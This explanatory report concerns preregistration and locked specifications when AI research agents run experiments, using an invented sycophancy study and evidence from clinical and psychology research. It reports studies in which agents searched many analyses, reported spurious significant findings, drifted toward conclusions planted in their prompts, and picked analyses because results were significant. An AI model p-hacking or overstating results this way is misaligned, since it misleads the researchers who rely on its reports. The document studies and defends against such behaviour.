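# Preregistration and locked specifications for experiments run by AI

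## Preregistration, trial protocols and the handing of experiments to AI

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, with a time stamp, before anyone can know the results. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics use it to keep themselves from fitting their questions or analysis to the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, trace the idea to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that a hypothesis should be put as a question before making the observations that test it. A 1997 US law was the first to require the registration of clinical trials. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 an international committee of medical editors had made registration a condition of publication.

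Research agents now run a growing share of experiments. These are AI systems that write code, run experiments and report results with little or no human help between steps. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used AI agents that write and run code. People who hand an experiment to an agent can still fix the plan in advance, and can set up the computer so that the agent cannot alter the plan.

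### From the question to the verdict

The following discussion uses one invented example throughout. A team has a new method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots. It hopes the method makes a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. The team gives a research agent the code for the method, a base model to train, some computing time and a one-sentence brief: find out whether the method reduces sycophancy without loss of capability.

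That sentence leaves nearly everything open. The table lists the choices roughly in the order in which they come up.

| Choice | Options in the sycophancy experiment | How it can turn the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Agreeing with false claims, praising bad work, or both | The method may cure one and leave the other untouched |
| Hypothesis | Any reduction, or one large enough to matter to users | A tiny but real effect passes only the looser version |
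| Model and training | Which base model, which settings, how many runs | An effect in a small model may vanish in a large one |
| Baseline (the existing method used for comparison) | The base model as it stands, or the same model after the usual training | Extra training of any kind might account for the whole gain |
| Data | Which test conversations, and whether the agent sees them during development | The agent may tune the method to the test that judges it |
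| Metric | How often the model drops a correct answer under pressure, or a flattery score from a second model | The two can point in opposite directions |
| Stopping rule | After a set number of runs, or once a gap appears | Stopping at a good moment catches lucky fluctuations |
| Exclusions | Whether to count crashed runs, refusals and garbled answers | If a refusal counts as "not sycophantic", a model that refuses everything wins |
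| Analysis | The average over runs or the best run; which statistical test | The best of five runs overstates any method |
| Verdict rule | How far capability may fall before "without loss" is false | A two-point drop passes under one rule and fails under another |
| Reporting | Every result, or the ones that fit the story | Readers cannot discount for tests they never hear about |

The verdict rule turns the numbers into "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". Any choice in the table is decisive if a different choice could change the verdict.

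Some choices that look clerical can change an experiment's result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, checked roughly 30 psychology articles for how researchers excluded reaction times that were too fast. Some excluded times below 100 milliseconds, others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300, and others removed the fastest 2.5%. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them afterwards. Experiments on language models involve even more such choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the handling of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

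### Ways of committing in advance

Preregistration is the simplest commitment. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* breaks it into three parts: specifying the design and analysis beforehand, posting the plan in a discoverable repository before seeing the outcomes, and reporting all of the planned analyses. People tend to forget the last part, but without it a researcher could register ten tests and publish only one.

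Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, separates registering a directional prediction, which shows that the theory came before the data, from registering an analysis plan, which limits how the evidence is produced. A prediction such as "The new method will reduce sycophancy" barely constrains the analysis, and a plan can fix every step of an analysis without predicting anything.

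Registered reports add peer review to preregistration, and Chambers and Tzavella describe two stages of it. Before the study, reviewers judge the question, theory, methods and analysis plan. If the journal approves them, it grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the protocol and interpret the results in line with the evidence. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers met these conditions. They may not reopen the argument about hypotheses or methods, because by then they know the results.

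Clinical trials have the most detailed plans. ACRP's *Protocol*, a glossary entry from an association of clinical research professionals, gives the international definition of a trial protocol as a document that describes a trial's objectives, design, methodology, statistical considerations and organisation. The term also covers later amendments. A separate statistical analysis plan sets out how the data will be analysed. In their *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (2025), Chan, Boutron and colleagues list 34 items that a protocol should contain at a minimum. Under the item on outcomes, a protocol for a trial measuring blood pressure has to specify which pressure the analysis uses, whether it takes the final value or the change from the start, how it summarises the results across patients, and at what time point.

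None of these documents physically stops the researcher from departing from the plan. They work because others can compare the plan with the report. A locked specification, by contrast, is a plan that the agent running the experiment cannot change, because files, permissions or approvals prevent it. In the example, the team might keep the test conversations and the scoring script on a machine where the agent can submit a model but cannot edit anything. A plan can be locked without being registered, since a company can lock a specification that no outsider ever sees. Registering a plan publicly also doesn't lock it, because the agent may still be able to overwrite the working copy.

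### How a search produces false positives

Most of these experiments produce a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant when p is below 0.05, so a single test of an ineffective method has a 5% chance of a false positive.

If an agent runs 20 independent tests of a useless method, and each has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 64%. With 14 tests it is already a little over half, and with 100 it exceeds 99%.

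Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the chance of a false positive rises more slowly with each added test than it would if the tests were independent. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher with two correlated outcome measures who tests each of them and also their average. This gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. They then let the simulated researcher make three more choices: whether to collect extra data if the first test failed, whether to include gender in the analysis, and whether to drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four kinds of flexibility combined, 60.7% of the simulated studies found an effect that did not exist.

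P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting one because its result is favourable. A related practice is HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, which Kerr (1998) defined as presenting a hypothesis informed by the results as if it had come before them. The agent would be HARKing if it found that the new method reduces flattery but not agreement with false claims, and then opened its report by presenting a reduction in flattery as its original hypothesis.

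In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe what they thought was the most common case, in which a researcher runs only one test but the data suggested which one. Let y be the data, φ the analytic choices and T the test. A preregistered test is T(y; φ), with φ fixed beforehand. Fishing means computing the test for many values of φ and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken's case is T(y; φ(y)), because different data would have suggested a different test. The forking paths are the many defensible analyses that one question and one dataset allow. A researcher who ran only one of them can honestly deny having fished, but the p-value is still wrong. For example, suppose an agent has two independent measures of sycophancy and tests only the one with the larger standardised gap, at the 5% level. Its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if it had run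 both tests and kept the better result.

When the number of tests is known, false positives can easily be controlled by using a stricter threshold for each test. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the overall chance of a false positive returns to just under 5%. With forking paths, where the choice of analysis depends on the data, there is no known number of tests to divide by. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Preregistration Revolution* that by the end of an analysis it may be impossible to reconstruct which analyses would have been chosen if the data had been different. AI agents have the same problem. Gunsilius and colleagues saw agents apply corrections of this kind on their own initiative, but with little effect, because the set of analyses they corrected for had been chosen by looking at the data.

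This is why methodologists insist on separating confirmatory work, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which searches data for claims to test later. Exploration is legitimate, and most discoveries start there, but its p-values do not carry their usual meaning, so readers need to know which kind of work produced a result. In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2012) complained that psychologists almost never committed to an analysis before seeing the data, and that reviewers had almost no way to tell how much an analysis had been tuned.

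### What changes when an agent runs the experiment

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work of a typical "AI scientist" system into four stages: generating a hypothesis, executing experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. A person supplies the prompt, sometimes with the data and the criteria for success. The experimental stage is a loop in which a language model reads the instructions and files and writes a command, the computer runs it, and the output is added to the text the model uses to write its next command. In the sycophancy experiment, the agent would look for test conversations, write a training script, fix the crashes, train a model, read the scores, adjust something and train again, perhaps for days, and then draft a report. Most of the choices in the table are made inside that loop, often in a line of code that nobody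 thought of as a choice. The agent has usually looked at the data before it settles on a hypothesis, so φ depends on y almost by default.

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant finding between 54% and 98% of the time. The request encouraged them to search for one, so these figures are weak evidence about how agents behave under neutral instructions, though a request to "find something interesting" is not unusual.

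Agents can also search through many analyses quickly and cheaply. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents fit 100 different models to a dataset, in ten rounds of ten, and then choose one to report. A whole analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Some agents had a paragraph in their instructions stating a belief, for instance that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and others had the opposite belief. Nobody told them to reach a particular result, but the two groups drifted to opposite conclusions from the same data. Of 160 reports, 86% passed a methodological review by another AI. Reviewers who see only the finished report can catch little, because each analysis path is defensible on its own. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents make plausible positive results abundant, while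 the experiments that could refute them remain as expensive as before in fields where answers can only be checked against nature.

Some economists have argued against preregistration on the grounds that experiments can be cheap. Vaccaro, who studies experiments in which AI agents are the participants, quotes a 2023 paper in which Horton and colleagues saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit how much researchers searched for results, and that something has to replace that limit. The need seems real, but preregistration is a less convincing remedy, since a time stamp proves little if the researcher could have run the whole experiment an hour earlier. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) starts from this weakness. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their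 pilot runs, but this depends on their honesty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists preregistering the main comparison and disclosing every test among the steps that current agents most often omit.

Delegation also separates the team that plans an experiment from the agent that runs it. A psychologist who preregisters a study usually runs it too, and mostly has to guard against hindsight and misremembering the plan. An AI agent has no memory of what the team meant, so it works from the text and fills in whatever the text leaves open. Medicine has long used a similar division. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) lists trial design among the responsibilities of the sponsor, the organisation behind the trial, and compliance with the protocol among those of the investigator who treats the patients. But an investigator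 is a trained professional who can ask about anything unclear and is personally accountable for departures from the protocol.

However, software allows controls that human researchers would not tolerate or could not undergo. The team can lock files and log every command. Luo and colleagues tested how well an AI auditor could spot methodological failures in automated research. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. An agent can also start again with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how far an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. They rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and compare how often it picks the same analysis when the result is favourable with how often it picks it overall. One agent that had explicitly tried to restrain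 its own search still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Dividing out this tendency brought the false positive rate in their simulations back to near 5%.

### Evidence and authority

Preregistration is meant to make evidence trustworthy. Someone who hands an experiment to an agent may also want authority over it, meaning that a human made the decisive choices or at least knowingly left them to the agent. Few people needed to distinguish these aims in human research, because a person wrote the plan. But an agent can easily preregister a plan whose decisive choices no human made or knowingly left to it, which serves the first aim but not the second.

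If the agent in the sycophancy experiment writes, registers and follows its own plan, the p-value is valid, but the agent has still decided what sycophancy is and how much capability the team should be willing to give up. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated test. This would strengthen the evidence considerably, but it would give people no more authority over such decisions unless a person approved the entries. The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues leaves even more to the agent, which chooses its analysis freely before the method corrects the p-value. They prefer this to full pre-specification, which would prevent the problem but also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful.

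The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. A team member might watch the scores come in, tell the agent to switch metrics and drop a bad run, and stop the experiment when the gap looks good. A human has then made every decisive choice, but the result is worthless as a test because those choices depended on the scores.

Trial protocols deal separately with keeping the statistics accurate and recording who makes the decisions. The checklist by Chan and colleagues includes items on outcomes and statistics, but it also calls for a statement of what authority the sponsor and funders have over design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Another item covers who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision to end the trial. Readers can use these last two items to identify who was responsible for a decision, although neither makes a p-value more accurate.

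In the sycophancy experiment, both aims apply to the phrase "without loss of capability". The team can use statistics to test whether a model's score has fallen by more than two points. But whether a two-point loss is acceptable in exchange for a less sycophantic model depends on what the team wants the model for, so an agent that sets the limit itself is making that decision for the team, even if it does so before the first run.

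## What committing in advance has achieved in human research

In medicine and psychology, researchers have mostly judged preregistration by the share of studies with positive results. If people used to pick favourable outcomes and analyses, that share should fall once they have to commit to a plan. The measure is rough, because the share can also fall when treatments get weaker or hypotheses get bolder.

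### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

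More frequent comparison with effective alternatives doesn't explain the drop in the success rate, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Fuller publication of failures doesn't explain it either. The institute's large trials nearly always reach publication, so few earlier failures would have been missing.

The best evidence for registration comes from the outcomes that investigators had not declared as primary. In 12 of the 25 later trials, they reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure of this kind. If they had been free to make that measure the primary outcome afterwards, they could have announced a success. If none of these 12 trials is among the two that succeeded on their declared outcome, 14 of the 25 could have claimed success. That is 56%, almost exactly the rate among the earlier trials.

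However, other things also changed around 2000, when registration arrived, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Large trials often fail to show a clear benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin decline to call the link causal. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but their data can't show how much.

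### Registered outcomes and published ones

A registry entry does little unless somebody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It took the planned outcomes from a protocol written before the trial began or, if none was public, from the registry. If a paper openly declared a change, the outcome counted as correctly reported. Even under this lenient rule, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. Authors had dropped planned outcomes, presented primary outcomes as secondary ones, or added new outcomes without saying so. Undeclared additions averaged 5.4 per trial.

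The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public pre-trial protocol | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
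| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |

Primary outcomes were more often reported correctly in the journals where more trials had a public protocol. This could be a coincidence, since there were only five journals and two of them contributed eight trials between them. The pattern does not hold for secondary outcomes. Papers in the *New England Journal* reported 47% of these as planned, compared with 72% in the *BMJ*.

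All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires authors to declare and explain any change to a trial's outcomes. Their editors gave various reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, which had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. The editors of *Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be wrong, but CONSORT already lets authors change an outcome as long as they disclose the change.

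Goldacre and colleagues did not measure how often the switches altered a trial's conclusion, and some were surely harmless. They cite an earlier review of eight studies on this question, in which switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials. Registration had clearly not ended selective reporting by 2015, even in the most prestigious journals, but it let anyone with a few hours detect the practice and, if an editor agreed, publish the result.

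Medical researchers have since tried to improve the plans themselves. The 2025 SPIRIT checklist, by Chan and colleagues, asks investigators to state when they registered the trial and where readers can find the full protocol and statistical analysis plan. They must also say which patients each analysis will include, how they will handle missing data, and who will know which treatment a patient is receiving. If an item does not apply, they must say so and explain why, so that readers don't mistake an oversight for a decision. Reviews of trial protocols have found them more complete since the first SPIRIT checklist came out in 2013.

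A protocol can satisfy every item on the checklist and still describe a badly designed trial, so Chan and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge quality. Other people have to judge the design, starting with the research ethics committee, which must approve the protocol before the trial enrols anyone.

### Registered reports in psychology

Psychologists have tested a stronger form of commitment, the registered report, which a journal accepts before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

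A rough calculation suggests that the abnormal figure is the 96% of positive results in ordinary papers, rather than the 44% in registered reports. If a share π of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, and their studies have power P (the chance of detecting an effect that exists), the expected share of positive results at the usual 5% threshold is πP + 0.05(1 − π). At a power of 80%, a common target, a field would get only 80% positive results even if all its hypotheses were true. Reaching 96% would take a power of at least 96%, even if every hypothesis were true. At 80% power, the 44% in registered reports fits a field in which about half of the hypotheses are true. The calculation is crude, partly because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive in both groups.

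The 52-point gap has at least two sources. Registered reports limit the researcher's choice of analysis, and they stop journals from rejecting null results, which preregistration alone can't do. Researchers may also choose the format to test riskier hypotheses or to retest findings they doubt. Scheel and colleagues name publication bias and inflated false positives as plausible causes but don't estimate how much each contributes.

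The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a test of whether registered reports, which have fewer positive results, are also less interesting or less rigorous. Courtney Soderberg and Tim Errington led the study, which asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind, and rated the question and the methods before seeing the results. Registered reports had the higher average on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. The differences in novelty, and in whether the findings would inspire new research, were small enough that ordinary papers might be slightly better on those criteria.

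The Center promotes registered reports, so it had a stake in the answer. About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, so the difference is unlikely to come entirely from careful researchers choosing the format, although a researcher may still save the best idea for it. Registered reports should also have better methods because reviewers see the plan before the study is run, when the flaws they find can still be fixed.

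### Preregistration without a reviewer

Most preregistered studies do not go through such a review. Vaccaro sums up the early evidence as showing smaller effects and more null results in preregistered studies. This is well supported for registered reports, but the evidence for ordinary preregistration is much weaker, and some of the comparisons that favour it combined the two.

One group of psychologists compared preregistered studies with studies that were not preregistered, leaving out registered reports. They took 193 studies that had earned a prize or a badge for preregistration and paired each with a similar study from the same year that had no preregistration. In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could have been due to chance. The preregistered studies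 had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and 55% of them had calculated in advance how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others.

This comparison may slightly understate the benefits of preregistration. In the preregistered studies, the team counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis, while in the others they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones that nobody had a reason to p-hack. Still, a large effect on p-hacking should have shown up. The researchers who preregistered seem to have gained better planning, which is useful but isn't the main purpose of preregistration.

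*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) covers every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Claesen and colleagues excluded 11 of the articles' 38 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. For the remaining 27 studies, they compared the plan with the paper on six points and gave the authors the benefit of the doubt wherever the plan was vague.

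Two studies followed their plan completely, and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose. These were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), two areas where a small change can most easily alter a result.

The 89% includes studies with trivial departures as well as serious ones. Adding a significance test counts as a departure, and so does replacing the planned model. In one study, the researchers had planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. They disclosed this in the paper, but if they hadn't, the study would have counted as having an undisclosed deviation. We can therefore infer little from the figure about how many conclusions were wrong. It does show that readers could not take the badge as a sign that the study went as planned.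 The journal awarded the badge to studies that had a plan, and nobody had reviewed those plans.

A larger study suggests that these problems persisted beyond the early years of preregistration. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) assessed 300 psychology studies. The plans often had too little detail for another researcher to conduct the study from the plan alone, and undisclosed departures were again frequent. Neither problem changed detectably over time, but longer and more structured templates typically produced more usable plans. Researchers were best at specifying how they would measure their variables. Plans and papers differed mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions.

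Even leading advocates of preregistration have misreported what they preregistered. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, two of the best-known critics of flexible analysis, published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects using large samples, preregistration and open materials, and then repeated one another's studies. The team reported a replication rate of 86% and credited these practices. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because it wrongly stated that the analyses supporting its main claim had been preregistered.

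Two other researchers, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, examined the project's registered documents. The laboratories had preregistered the individual studies. Nobody had preregistered the analysis behind the paper's main claim, although the paper stated otherwise. The project originally set out to test a different question, which was whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal also objected that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

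The retraction shows that researchers can have a plan for each part of a project and still be free to choose its overall conclusion. Expert authors and the journal's reviewers all missed this problem, and two sceptics found it because the registered documents were public and they read them. The retraction does not show that the 16 effects are false or that the practices don't work.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

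People who preregister voluntarily differ from those who don't. They may be younger, more conscientious or more worried about their field's reputation, and such people might report more honestly even without preregistering. If so, simple comparisons of the two groups overstate the effect of preregistration. Comparisons can also understate it, for example if researchers preregister mainly when they expect hostile readers and therefore choose their safest hypothesis.

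The heart trials largely avoid this problem because registration became mandatory for careful and careless researchers alike, but much else changed in the same years. The matched studies in psychology compare work from the same period, but the researchers chose whether to preregister. The heart trials show a huge difference, while the 193 matched pairs show none. The most natural explanation is that they tested different things. A large publicly funded trial has a declared primary outcome, a funder who oversees the work and an ethics committee that has read the protocol, whereas a psychology study with a preregistration badge may have had only a page of notes that nobody but the researcher opened.

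Most scientists think the abilities studied in parapsychology, such as telepathy, don't exist, so a significant result in that field is probably a false positive. Wiseman and Watt (2026) recount in *Study preregistration* that parapsychologists used an early form of registered report long before mainstream psychologists did, and that these reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. Researchers chose which format to use, so the studies in each format may have differed, but a difference in how many hypotheses were true is unlikely to explain the result.

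The case for registered reports rests so far on observational studies. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence, and Nosek (2022) set out a plan for one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (SIPS, 2026), a review of the psychological research, still describes the evidence as limited.

### Machine learning before research agents

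Machine learning researchers came to preregistration late and have used it little. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, checked the policies of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. Gundersen finds none of the possible arguments against the format convincing, despite the paper's title. For instance, an earlier survey by Gundersen and a colleague had classed 81% of the papers at top AI conferences as experimental, which counters the argument that AI research is too theoretical to need registered reports.

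The practical obstacles are more serious. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with one deadline and one round of review, so reviewers cannot judge a plan first and the results later. Researchers also compete to publish new ideas first, and an extra round of review delays publication by months. Gundersen accepts that the format suits only work that tests a hypothesis, and that it fits journals better than conferences. This excludes a lot of work in a field where a method can be out of date within a year.

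A few researchers still tried to adapt the process to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Their workshops in 2020 and 2021 invited authors to submit a proposal with a method and an experimental protocol but no results. Reviewers chose which proposals to accept, and those authors then ran the experiments and could publish the outcome whether or not the idea had worked. The workshops showed that the format is feasible, but they did not change how the main programme selects papers.

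*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) adapts preregistration to studies that aim to predict well, which may have no hypothesis or p-value. It proposes a short template meant to keep researchers from letting the data influence decisions that should be made beforehand, and from accidentally reusing test data until it no longer gives a reliable measure of performance. The paper also reports a qualitative study of how machine learning researchers used the template. The study gives a sense of how the template fits into a researcher's work, but doesn't estimate how many false results it would prevent.

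Machine learning has relied on other protections, mainly shared benchmarks with fixed test data and the publication of code. Vaccaro grants that fixed tests and metrics leave a researcher fewer choices, but argues that open code solves a different problem. It lets another team rerun the final experiment and get the same numbers, but doesn't show them the prompts, models and settings that the researcher tried and abandoned first. In the sycophancy example, a published training script would reproduce the best of the agent's 40 attempts without revealing the other 39.

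### Detail, outside review and checking

Economists have the clearest evidence on what a registration needs to contain. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. P-hacking shows up in such a collection as an excess of results just past the threshold for significance. They found no meaningful difference in p-hacking between preregistered trials and the rest, but preregistered trials that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of it. Economists can register a trial without such a plan, and an entry that names only a topic and an outcome leaves most choices about the analysis open.

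Economists who write complete plans may be more scrupulous to begin with, so this result has the same weakness as the comparisons in psychology. But it fits the other evidence, in which registration alone has the weakest support and the strongest results come from formats where someone other than the researcher examines a detailed plan.

A team that hands an experiment to an agent can now easily get a detailed plan, because a language model can fill in a long template in minutes. But the warning from Chan and colleagues applies especially to such a plan, which may be fluent and complete and still describe a poor experiment. Someone has to judge, for example, whether the chosen test of sycophancy measures what the team cares about, and that takes about as long as it did before.

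Checking the report against the plan also takes up a larger share of the total time when an agent runs the experiment. The check takes one to seven hours, which is short compared with a clinical trial that lasted years but much longer than an analysis that an agent finishes in 15 minutes. Software may take over part of the comparison. If it doesn't, teams will probably do what the medical journals did and leave the checking to any interested reader.

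People wrote the plans in all of these studies, so the results concern the quality of the evidence, not who had authority over the experiment. Registered reports come closest to covering both, because outsiders approve the decisive choices before there are results to defend. A team could likewise approve the decisive choices in a plan drafted by an agent before the experiment runs.

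## Fixing the hypothesis and the rule for the verdict

A plan has to state its decisive choices before a team can approve them. The team in the sycophancy example starts with the claim that its new training method reduces sycophancy without loss of capability. To reach a verdict on that claim, the plan needs a prediction, a quantity to estimate, a statistical test and a verdict rule. The agent will fill in whatever the team leaves blank, and its choices can reverse the conclusion.

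### From a claim to a quantity

The prediction has to name something observable that should happen if the claim is true, because nobody can observe sycophancy in general. The team might predict that when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer, a model trained with the new method will abandon the answer less often than one given the usual training. For capability, it might predict that scores on a general test will fall by less than two points. The first prediction is narrower than the claim because it doesn't cover flattery about bad work. The team should either narrow the claim or add a prediction about flattery. Otherwise the agent may report a result about disputed answers as a result about sycophancy.

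A prediction alone doesn't specify what to calculate. Clinical researchers had the same problem, and in 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes guidelines for drug regulators and companies, adopted an addendum on it, *ICH E9(R1)*. Under the addendum, investigators first define an estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect they want to know. They then choose an estimator, the method they will use to calculate a number, called the estimate. If they choose the method first, the way it handles awkward cases can determine which question the trial answers without anyone noticing.

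An estimand has five attributes, and each has a counterpart in the sycophancy experiment.

| Attribute | Trial of a blood-pressure drug | Sycophancy experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug, compared with a placebo | The new method, compared with the usual training for the same computing time |
| Population | Adults with high blood pressure | Training runs of one base model, tested on factual disputes in which the user is wrong |
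| Variable | Change in blood pressure after 12 weeks | Whether the model abandons its correct answer |
| Intercurrent events | Patients who stop the drug or start another one | Refusals count as abandoned answers; if training becomes unstable, the agent tests the last saved model |
| Summary measure | Difference between the group averages | Difference between the average rates of abandoned answers, in percentage points |

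Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. In a diabetes trial, a patient whose blood sugar stays high may start a second drug, so later readings reflect both drugs. The addendum describes five strategies. Investigators can use the later readings anyway, estimate what they would have been without the second drug, or count the need for a second drug as a failure of the first. They can also use only the earlier readings, or restrict the question to patients who would never need the second drug. Each strategy defines a different effect, so the data can't show which one is right.

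The choice matters just as much when a model refuses to answer. Suppose each model faces 1,000 disputes. After the usual training, the model abandons 300 correct answers and never refuses. After the new method, it abandons 150 and refuses in 200 cases. If the agent counts refusals as failures, the failure rate rises from 30% to 35%. If it leaves refusals out, the rate falls to about 19% (150 of 800). If it counts them as holding firm, the rate falls to 15%. An agent could easily defend leaving refusals out as routine data cleaning, but this may remove the hardest conversations from only one side of the comparison.

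The addendum also separates intercurrent events from missing data. If the new method makes training unstable, the instability is part of the method's effect and belongs in the result. If a power cut destroys a training run, the agent has lost data and can repeat the run.

### Telling a null result from an inconclusive one

The usual significance test compares the data with what we would expect if the true effect were exactly zero. With enough data, even an effect too small to matter will be significant. A non-significant result can mean either that the method does nothing useful or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect, even a large one.

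To separate these cases, the team has to state the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest reduction that would make the method worth using. Suppose the team chooses five percentage points. The number depends on the resources the method needs and how much harm an abandoned answer does, so a person has to set or approve it, as with the two-point limit on lost capability.

Equivalence testing uses such a number to show that an effect is negligible. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) explain the standard procedure in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*. Let δ be the true effect and Δ the smallest effect of interest. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that δ ≥ Δ and one of the hypothesis that δ ≤ −Δ. If the tests reject both, the researcher concludes that δ lies between −Δ and Δ. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether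 the 90% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

The sycophancy team needs only the upper limit, since a method that increases sycophancy has failed too. Its verdict rule could be:

- Supported, if the whole 90% interval for the reduction in abandoned answers lies above five points and the whole 90% interval for the loss of capability lies below two points.
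- Not supported, if the whole interval for the reduction lies below five points or the whole interval for the loss lies above two.
- Inconclusive in every other case.

If the claim is false, at least one of its two parts is false, and that part has at most a 5% chance of passing. Because both parts must pass, the rule needs no correction for running two tests. The chance of wrongly declaring a true claim "not supported" can reach about 10%, because failing either part is enough.

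The table applies the rule to five possible results, assuming that capability has held up.

| Estimated reduction (points) | 90% interval | Whole interval above zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 to 12 | Yes | Supported |
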